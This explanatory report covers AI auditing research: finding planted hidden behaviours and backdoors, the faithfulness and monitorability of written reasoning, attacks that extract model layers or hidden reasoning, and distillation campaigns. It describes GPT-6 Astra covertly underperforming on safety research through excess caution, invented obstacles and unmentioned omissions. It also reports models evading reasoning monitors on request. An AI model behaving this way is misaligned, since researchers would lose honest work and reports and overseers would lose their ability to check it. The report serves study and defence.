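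Tools that read or alter activations helped in the easiest cases, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, though they sometimes supplied the decisive clue. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in eight with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of governments. With a tool that supplied the first words of the model's answers, it succeeded in 15.

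More often the agent had the evidence but did not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these. The agent was Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger agent might do better on both counts.

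The hardest models to audit were those trained on sample conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. Across all the tools, the agent found their planted behaviour in 22.2% of runs, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of the 56 models a model with a real hidden objective would most resemble, so a tool that has succeeded only on the easy ones deserves little confidence.

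AuditBench also leaves out two things that a company buying a model would want to know. The first is how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none, because every model in the benchmark has one and the agent gets ten guesses. The second is how well the agent would find a backdoor triggered only by three arbitrary tokens. Most of the benchmark's behaviours appear whenever the right subject comes up, so persistent questioning has a fair chance of revealing them, but it has almost no chance of triggering such a backdoor.

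### Tracing a backdoor in the data or the weights

Some tools look for traces of the backdoor itself, and each needs something an auditor may lack. *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function* (Li, 2025) searches the fine-tuning data for poisoned examples using an influence function, which estimates how much a model's output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. Poisoned examples can stand out by their influence even if their text looks normal and the auditor doesn't know the trigger. However, the auditor needs the fine-tuning data, and the calculation has traditionally required too much computation for large models.

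Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare the weights of each neuron (a unit that produces one activation) in a fine-tuned model with those of the same neuron before fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find what fine-tuning had added to models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours. The comparison requires a clean earlier version of the model, which doesn't exist if the poison was in the web text from which the model first learned, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

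Their method also assumes that single neurons are readable, which advocates of sparse autoencoders largely reject. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports new evidence from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture this way, because a neuron with an innocent meaning may do something different in combination with another. This objection is serious for security because an attacker needs only one combination that the auditor has missed.

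Many published defences detect a backdoor without removing it, and removal is hard to confirm. Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide it instead. Training a model to stop misbehaving could likewise leave the behaviour in place behind a different trigger. Restoring a version from before the poisoning and retraining it without any suspect data is more reliable, if the developer has kept that version and can identify the suspect data. An operator who only rents the model cannot restore or retrain it and would have to switch to another one.

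### Audits before release in 2026

Developers now use some of these tools on their own models before releasing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but represents activations in words instead of numbered features. One copy of the model describes a list of activations in plain English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description. Both are trained to bring the rebuilt activations closer to the originals.

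During the audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Training rewards a description for being useful to the second copy, not directly for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to an auditing agent, which was better than agents without it at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The agent could succeed without the training data, which the successful human teams in 2025 could search.

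A model that detects a test may behave differently, making the test less informative about real use. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, discusses how Anthropic dealt with this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, worked better than more complicated methods. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now works on problems where it can measure whether a method helps.

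OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that models that think a lot about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were worth running. Because OpenAI cannot test a model in every situation it might meet, it uses fixed tests, AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring of real use.

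There is less evidence on whether such audits would catch a model that commits sabotage. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that the company's pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage it overtly. A model trained to hide its sabotage would presumably be harder to catch, since the hardest models to audit in AuditBench were those trained to hide their behavior.

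Outsiders have also begun to take part. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Goodfire, is to place interpretability researchers inside the company to analyse its models' internals and monitor training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

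Anthropic's interpretability team has lowered its ambitions for now. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team's main aim used to be a full understanding of how models work. Over the past year it has moved to research that could improve safety within about 18 months, especially detecting bad intentions that a model does not state and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that auditors may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

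The other reason is a growing number of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating an incident is in one respect easier than auditing a new model, because the investigators already know what the model did and can examine its activations from when it did it. The insurer could do this if its assistant sent a claim file to a stranger, provided it had kept a record of the exchange and had access to the weights.

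## The hint experiments: whether written reasoning reveals why a model answered

To find out why the insurer's assistant sent a claim file to a stranger, investigators would probably start with its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. It is in plain English, and investigators can read it without access to the model's weights. An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the output, but one that doesn't can still persuade people, as the assistant's false claim that the customer had asked for a copy might.

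### LIME, SHAP and a classifier that hides its bias

Before language models wrote out their reasoning, engineers often explained a classifier's decisions with attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the classifier's answers and fits a simple formula to them. SHAP adds each part of the input to different combinations of the others and averages the change in the result. Suppose a lender's program scores an applicant 40 with no information, 60 with only the income, 50 with only the postcode and 80 with both. Income adds 20 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 25. The postcode gets the other 15 points of the 40-point increase.

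LIME and SHAP both feed the classifier inputs that no real person submitted. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest operator could exploit this. *SHLIME* (2025) describes the attack and tries to counter it. The operator adds a program that recognises artificial inputs, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. Real applicants get the biased decision, while artificial ones get a decision based on a harmless factor. LIME and SHAP then point to the harmless factor, and a regulator who relies on them finds no bias. The attack worked even when the classifier used for real applicants was extremely racist. The regulator could still find the bias by comparing decisions about real applicants, because the attack leaves those unchanged.

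### How a hint experiment works

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, the hint had presumably changed its answer, and the researchers checked whether the model had acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. The measure is:

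faithfulness rate = changed answers where the model acknowledged the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, then answers C when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If hints change 100 answers out of 500 in this way, and the model's written reasoning mentions the hint in 25 of those 100, its faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 400 answers do not count because the hint had no visible effect to mention.

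*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so readers could not take a detailed explanation as a sign of honesty.

Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the faithfulness rate modestly before it levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for a higher reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. The second result is more worrying for security because exploiting a grader is misconduct.

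### Results by hint and by model

Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The table shows how often the models acknowledged five kinds of hint that had changed their answers.

| Hint | What the model read | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
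| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags beside the question give this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged hints that involved rule-breaking, such as a stolen answer key, much more often than hints that applied social pressure, such as a professor's opinion. An injected email that reads like routine business, as EchoLeak's did, may be more like the professor's opinion, and so less likely to appear in a model's written reasoning.

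Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may also have changed.

Acknowledgement rates depend heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. For the figures in the table, a model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which put acknowledgement of the professor's opinion at 53.9%. A second method, which first searched for telltale words and used judges only for unclear cases, put it at 97.3%. Presumably, many models mentioned the professor and then justified the answer on other grounds. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

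The models mentioned the hint less often in their final answers than in their reasoning, 28.6% of the time compared with about 87.5% in a rougher keyword count. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it 93% of the time in its reasoning but never in its answers, so users would have seen no mention of it if the operator had withheld the reasoning.

Asking a model afterwards can reveal that it saw a hint its written reasoning didn't mention. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models acknowledged sycophancy hints in their reasoning 43.6% of the time, but confirmed seeing the hint 89.1% of the time when asked directly. A model can see a hint without following it, so even a truthful "yes" doesn't show whether the hint caused the answer.

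Hint experiments mainly detect one kind of unfaithfulness, in which a model settles on an answer and then makes up a justification. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two others. A model may need to write the text to reach its answer, even though the words do not describe its computation. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer gets worse. A model may also encode information in its choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning should lower its performance.

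### Why incomplete reasoning can still reveal misconduct

A security monitor does not need a complete account of a model's computation. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Anyone who knows that fact can still follow the reasoning. The researchers therefore measure monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

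Some evidence supports this approach. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that monitors reading the reasoning of advanced models reliably caught the models cheating on coding tasks. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitor during a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, but thinks the monitor would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity.

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the hint experiments had tested the wrong kind of task. A model can choose the answer a hint suggests without writing out any reasoning. But stealing a file through several computer systems takes planning, and if a model cannot do all the planning internally, it has to write some of it where a monitor can read it.

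Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found an exception. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record. To rule out justifications made up afterwards, they looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. They then removed one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model was right:

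R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the share of correct answers with the fact in the record, and p₀ is the share without it. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, R is 20%, so the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. For the patient's sex, the average was at least 19%, but the model almost never used it in its written reasoning.

The model might have considered the patient's sex only at the last moment, after reasoning about everything else. To test this, the researchers kept the reasoning from a record that omitted the patient's sex and added it only when the model had settled on an answer. The effect was about 7% of its normal size, so the patient's sex had mostly influenced the answer by changing the reasoning, even though the model did not mention it.

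Bürger and colleagues suspect that written reasoning becomes reliable when a model must devote many consecutive steps to a behaviour. If so, a multi-stage theft would be easier to detect than a slight preference for one supplier, which could bias a long comparison without ever being mentioned. Their experiments covered only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion weights, so their idea is untested for serious misconduct by larger models.

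Whether written reasoning reveals why a model answered also depends on what the model can do without it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can complete far more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can handle this way, measured in time, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, but the model often writes little or no reasoning anyway.

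### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI introduced its monitorability tests in December 2025 and released most of them in April 2026. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Some tests resemble the hint experiments. In others, the monitor must identify which steps the first model took to solve a problem, or whether its output has a certain property, such as containing code that cheats.

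*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the score as the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none of the innocent ones.

In the hint tests, some models switch to the hinted answer by chance, so Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 12 times with the hint and three times without. By the formula for R, the hint influenced at least 75% of the 12 answers. If the monitor detects that influence in only half of the 12, its score is 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or about 67%. The researchers once saw scores fall during a model's training, mostly because of noise from problems where the hint had no real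 effect. They now use 60% of the runs to select problems with a clear effect and calculate the score from the other 40%.

In the 2025 tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. Reading the reasoning still helps monitors with GPT-6 Astra, but less than it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes shorter reasoning and more often writes almost none. The difference is much smaller when the two models' reasoning is equally long.

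On some tests, however, Astra scores lower even at equal length. One of these tests adds a patient's own opinion to a health question. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gives what looks like an independent justification, much as in the original hint experiments. Astra's final answers mention the opinion more often than Sol's do, so a monitor should read both the reasoning and the final answer. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tends to describe a cheat as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly describes it as getting around a restriction.

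Models can also sometimes evade monitors when researchers tell them to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports a related test of whether models can change their reasoning on request. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra evades reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra partly because it was more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions in other tests.

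Other developers have begun to use the released tests. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma, which drafts whole blocks of text, was about as monitorable as Google's ordinary Gemma. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam scored about the same as GLM-5.3-Flash on some of the tests.

Customers still cannot easily compare the leading companies' models. Davies and Bearman looked for five disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind: outside access to the model's reasoning and relevant design details, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misconduct monitors miss, and how much better monitors do with the reasoning than without it. Each has been reported by at least one company, but no company has reported all five, and their methods differ. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models,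 though its reasoning is still readable and informative.

### Matched tasks that exposed covert underperformance

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety projects. It added unnecessary preparation, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One project to test models for sabotage made no progress for days, then moved quickly when the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published its investigation in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes it at length.

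The researchers built pairs of coding tasks to test the suspicion. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the code in each pair was technically the same. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, presenting one task as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was presented as capabilities research, and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two.

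The researchers then removed certain runs to see where the gap came from.

| Runs included | Gap in completed items |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where Astra wrote that it would withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where Astra expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

In most of the sessions that first worried the researchers, Astra had written no obvious decision to withhold help, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. A monitor that looked only for such a written decision would therefore have missed most of the problem.

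Ethical doubts are a better clue, but a poor trigger for alerts. In employees' everyday use, Astra expressed doubt in 7.9% of its reasoning on safety tasks and 2.9% on capabilities tasks, but it wrote that it would withhold help without telling the user in only 0.25% and 0.11% of requests, respectively. An alert for every doubt would flag about one in 13 safety tasks, and Astra may have done many of those properly. Doubt may also be more common on tasks that Astra does badly for other reasons, so the table does not prove that doubt caused the poor work.

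Astra's written reasoning did expose some cases that its reports to users would have hidden. When asked to export data that included a grading model's reasoning, Astra left that model's reasoning out and decided not to mention this. In another case, Astra chose not to repair code for an experiment that trained a model to evade monitors.

OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the training graders scored covert withholding higher than either refusing or doing the work, though OpenAI has not established that this caused the problem. OpenAI found no written evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but it cannot rule out motives that Astra did not write down.

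An open refusal would have been much less harmful, because the researcher could then have used another model. A researcher who isn't told that the work is incomplete may conclude that a sound method fails.

### What operators can decide from written reasoning

Incriminating reasoning is enough to justify pausing an agent. If the insurer's assistant writes that a letter contains an instruction for it to forward a claim file, stopping it causes a short delay at worst. Permanent measures, such as closing a customer's account, need more evidence because incriminating reasoning could be misleading too.

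Written reasoning can also help investigators decide what to test first. If it mentions one of the three outside letters the assistant read, they can start by rerunning the task with and without that letter. They might run it 20 times each way. If the assistant tries to send the file in 12 of the runs with the letter and in none of the runs without it, the letter is very probably the cause. The test requires a stored copy of the inputs and access to the same version of the model. A company that rents its model may lose that access when the provider updates it.

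An operator needs more than harmless-looking reasoning to close an incident, give an agent wider permissions or declare a model free of backdoors. For permissions, the operator can rely on limits enforced outside the model and on records of what the agent did. The operator can check whether a model is quietly doing poor work by using matched tasks like OpenAI's or by giving some of the same work to a different model.

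If developers penalise a model for writing about misconduct in its reasoning, it may learn to leave out the incriminating sentences and continue the misconduct. OpenAI therefore tries not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning.

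## Extracting a model from its published probabilities: when disclosure helps attackers

Written reasoning and other disclosures about how a model reaches its answers help investigators diagnose failures, but they can also help competitors copy the model. Until early 2024, for example, a paying customer could combine two minor settings in OpenAI's developer interface to work out the final layer of some of its models.

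### How a table of scores reveals the layer behind it

Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a list of d activations. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, W, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than d. For example, one of Meta's early LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a d of 4,096.

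Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference in size to attack the layer. In a toy model with d = 2 and four tokens, three prompts produce the activations (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0).

| Token | Weights in W | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
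| fish | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| bird | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

For prompt 1, the score of "bird" is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0.

The attacker sees only the three columns of scores. Each has four numbers, but the third column is exactly twice the second minus the first. Any further prompt will also give a combination of the first two columns, because the model had only two activations from which to calculate the scores. The number of columns that are not combinations of the others is called the rank. In general:

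Q = WH, so rank(Q) ≤ d

Q is the table of scores, with one column per prompt, and H holds the activations, each a vector of length d. With at least d varied prompts, the rank of Q is almost always exactly d. An attacker can therefore find d by adding prompts until the rank stops growing.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to the table, and counted the directions before the contributions dropped suddenly. The count was 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a d of 2,048. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model does use only 757 dimensions.

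The scores also reveal most of the information in W. In the toy model, the first two columns are W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix containing the first two sets of activations. The attacker knows the product but not the activations, so they recover W up to an unknown d × d matrix.

### What the attack recovered and how companies responded

The researchers knew of no commercial interface that published the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for only the five most likely tokens. It also had a "logit bias" setting, which let developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to restrict answers to certain words. The researchers could reconstruct the scores for the whole vocabulary by raising a few tokens at a time into the top five and then correcting for the bias.

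They tested five models with OpenAI's permission.

| OpenAI model | d | Cost of finding d | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five values of d. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the values of d for the GPT-3.5 models. Withholding them achieved little, because *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same leak and estimated d for gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

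A blog post by Carlini's team, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes the disclosure. The team warned the affected companies in December 2023 and gave them 90 days. Google then changed its interface, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' ability to use logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request. These limits made the attack much more expensive but not impossible, and broke some legitimate programs that relied on the combination. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

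Other defences would also have had drawbacks for customers. Adding noise to the scores makes them less useful, and limiting requests per prompt requires the company to track what every customer asks. The researchers also proposed a decoy that adds random extra dimensions to the final layer so that an attacker overestimates d.

The attack recovered one layer of models that are now obsolete. The researchers thought it probably could not recover a whole model, because the earlier layers include steps other than simple multiplication, and even one such step defeats the method. They saw no immediate practical harm in someone learning the final layer, though d gives a clue to the model's size. More recent leaks of this kind have been smaller. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed that 20 log-probabilities from one request reveal the number format a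 model uses, such as 16-bit or 32-bit.

Customers can benefit from the same leak. In the toy model, the score for "fish" always equals the score for "cat" plus the score for "dog". A different model would almost certainly break this pattern, so a customer who could see the scores would notice if the provider had secretly switched models. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using such patterns to identify a model and to detect certain kinds of update, though not updates that leave the final layer unchanged.

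### Explanations that reveal a model or its data

Researchers had already found that explanations of classifiers can leak information about the model. One common kind of explanation is the gradient, which lists how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding two points for every £1,000 of income and subtracting three for every missed payment. The gradient is (2, −3), so a single explanation reveals the lender's whole formula apart from any fixed starting score.

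In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) tested how much gradients help someone copy a more complicated model. They trained a new classifier to match the original's answers, and in some runs its gradients too. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without them. For two larger image classifiers, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, gave practically no protection.

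Explanations can also reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, membership alone would disclose a diagnosis. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, explain why gradients give this away. Training tends to make a model confident about the examples it has seen, so small changes to them barely affect the output and their gradients are small. The attacker calculates the spread of the numbers in the explanation, v, and applies a simple rule:

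v ≤ τ: probably in the training data

v > τ: probably not

Here τ is a threshold that the attacker can set by training similar models. If v is the sum of squared differences from the mean, then v is 0.02 for the explanation (0.1, −0.1, 0) and 14 for (2, −3, 1). With τ = 1, the attacker would guess that only the first record was in the training data.

The rule worked on shopping records and Texas hospital stays. It failed on two sets of images, where gradients varied too much between images, and did no better than guessing on census data and diabetic patients' records. The models for the last two had learned general patterns instead of memorising examples. By contrast, the Texas model was correct on 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones. Combining the explanation with the model's confidence worked no better than using the stronger of the two alone. A company that withheld explanations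 but still published confidence scores could therefore remain exposed.

Explanations that show users the most influential training examples are more dangerous. In some of Shokri and colleagues' tests, an attacker could use these explanations to reconstruct almost the entire training set. Unusual records, including those of minorities, were at particular risk.

An explanation can also expose the person it was written for, even if their record was never in the training data. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns £30,000 and each £1,000 above that adds two points. If a SHAP report attributes 20 points to someone's income, anyone who obtains the report can calculate that the person earns £40,000. The review *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) describes approximate versions of this attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.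 The remedy is to store such reports as carefully as the personal data behind them.

The review covers 25 studies and finds no type of explanation that is always unsafe and no defence that always works. In one study, trimming explanations and adding noise reduced leaks about training-data membership by 46.5% to 95%, with little loss of usefulness. In another, a small change to the explanations reduced the accuracy of copied models by less than one percentage point.

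Milli's and Shokri's teams tested only small classifiers, not generative models, and the review found very little work on explanations from language models. Carlini and colleagues write that the older copying methods do not scale to commercial language models, partly because users cannot adjust text in tiny steps as they can an image. These studies show that explanations can leak information, but a chatbot operator cannot use them to work out how much its own explanations would reveal.

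### OpenAI's decision to hide its models' reasoning

The nearest equivalent for a generative model is its written reasoning. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cites user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as the reasons.

OpenAI did not want to train the reasoning to look acceptable, because it wanted to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. Untrained reasoning might contain offensive or dangerous text, which OpenAI did not want users to see. The company acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and said it had taught the model to repeat any useful ideas in its answer.

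Developers objected on several grounds. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison was unhappy with the decision as someone who builds software on these models, and took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training on the reasoning. Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* criticises the fact that developers paid for every token of reasoning but did not receive even the summary. Goedecke accepts the secrecy but objects that programs get worse results when they can't keep the model's earlier reasoning, which pushes developers towards an OpenAI interface that stores it for them. Goedecke considers it "a bit underhanded" to promote that interface simply as faster and easier.

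In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they had recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They also reported finding passwords and personal details in the hidden parts of logs that developers had shared publicly.

### Copying models through ordinary requests

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation can reproduce much of the original model's ability without recovering its weights.

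Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

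The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy customer could easily produce. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of nearly identical prompts. It attributes the campaigns to the three companies largely from its own traffic records, which outsiders cannot check.

Other companies have made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation that began by early July and aimed to extract hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling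 models* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed Moonshot.

Critics see some hypocrisy in these complaints. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people have accused the same American companies of training on others' work without permission.

In November, OpenAI announced stronger protection for its models' reasoning. In its internal tests, attempts to extract that reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Adaptive attacks may succeed more often.

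Even completely hiding a model's reasoning would only partly prevent copying. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small agent on a stronger model's work and tested it on web tasks. The agent completed 41.5% of them when its training data included the stronger model's reasoning and 33.6%, about four fifths as many, when it did not. Cutting each piece of reasoning off after 250 characters reduced success further, to 26.8%.

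Attackers may be able to copy a model without querying it themselves, by buying other people's conversations with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct campaigns. The seller may be an ordinary customer whose requests don't look suspicious because they are normal use.

### The arguments for openness and for withholding

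Advocates of openness argue that customers need to know what they are relying on. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, says that undisclosed changes to a model can break the software built on it, make research impossible to reproduce and leave earlier safety audits out of date. Chauvin wants providers to announce every change and to offer log-probabilities so that customers can check, especially for models that nobody has much reason to steal. These measures would help the insurer check whether the assistant that sent out a claim file was still running the model the company had tested.

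Advocates of withholding information argue that some disclosures help competitors and criminals. Anthropic says that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so someone could use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It adds that if the distilled model's maker releases the weights, nobody can withdraw them. Anthropic also argues that distillation undermines American export controls on advanced chips, because it helps foreign companies catch up by other means.

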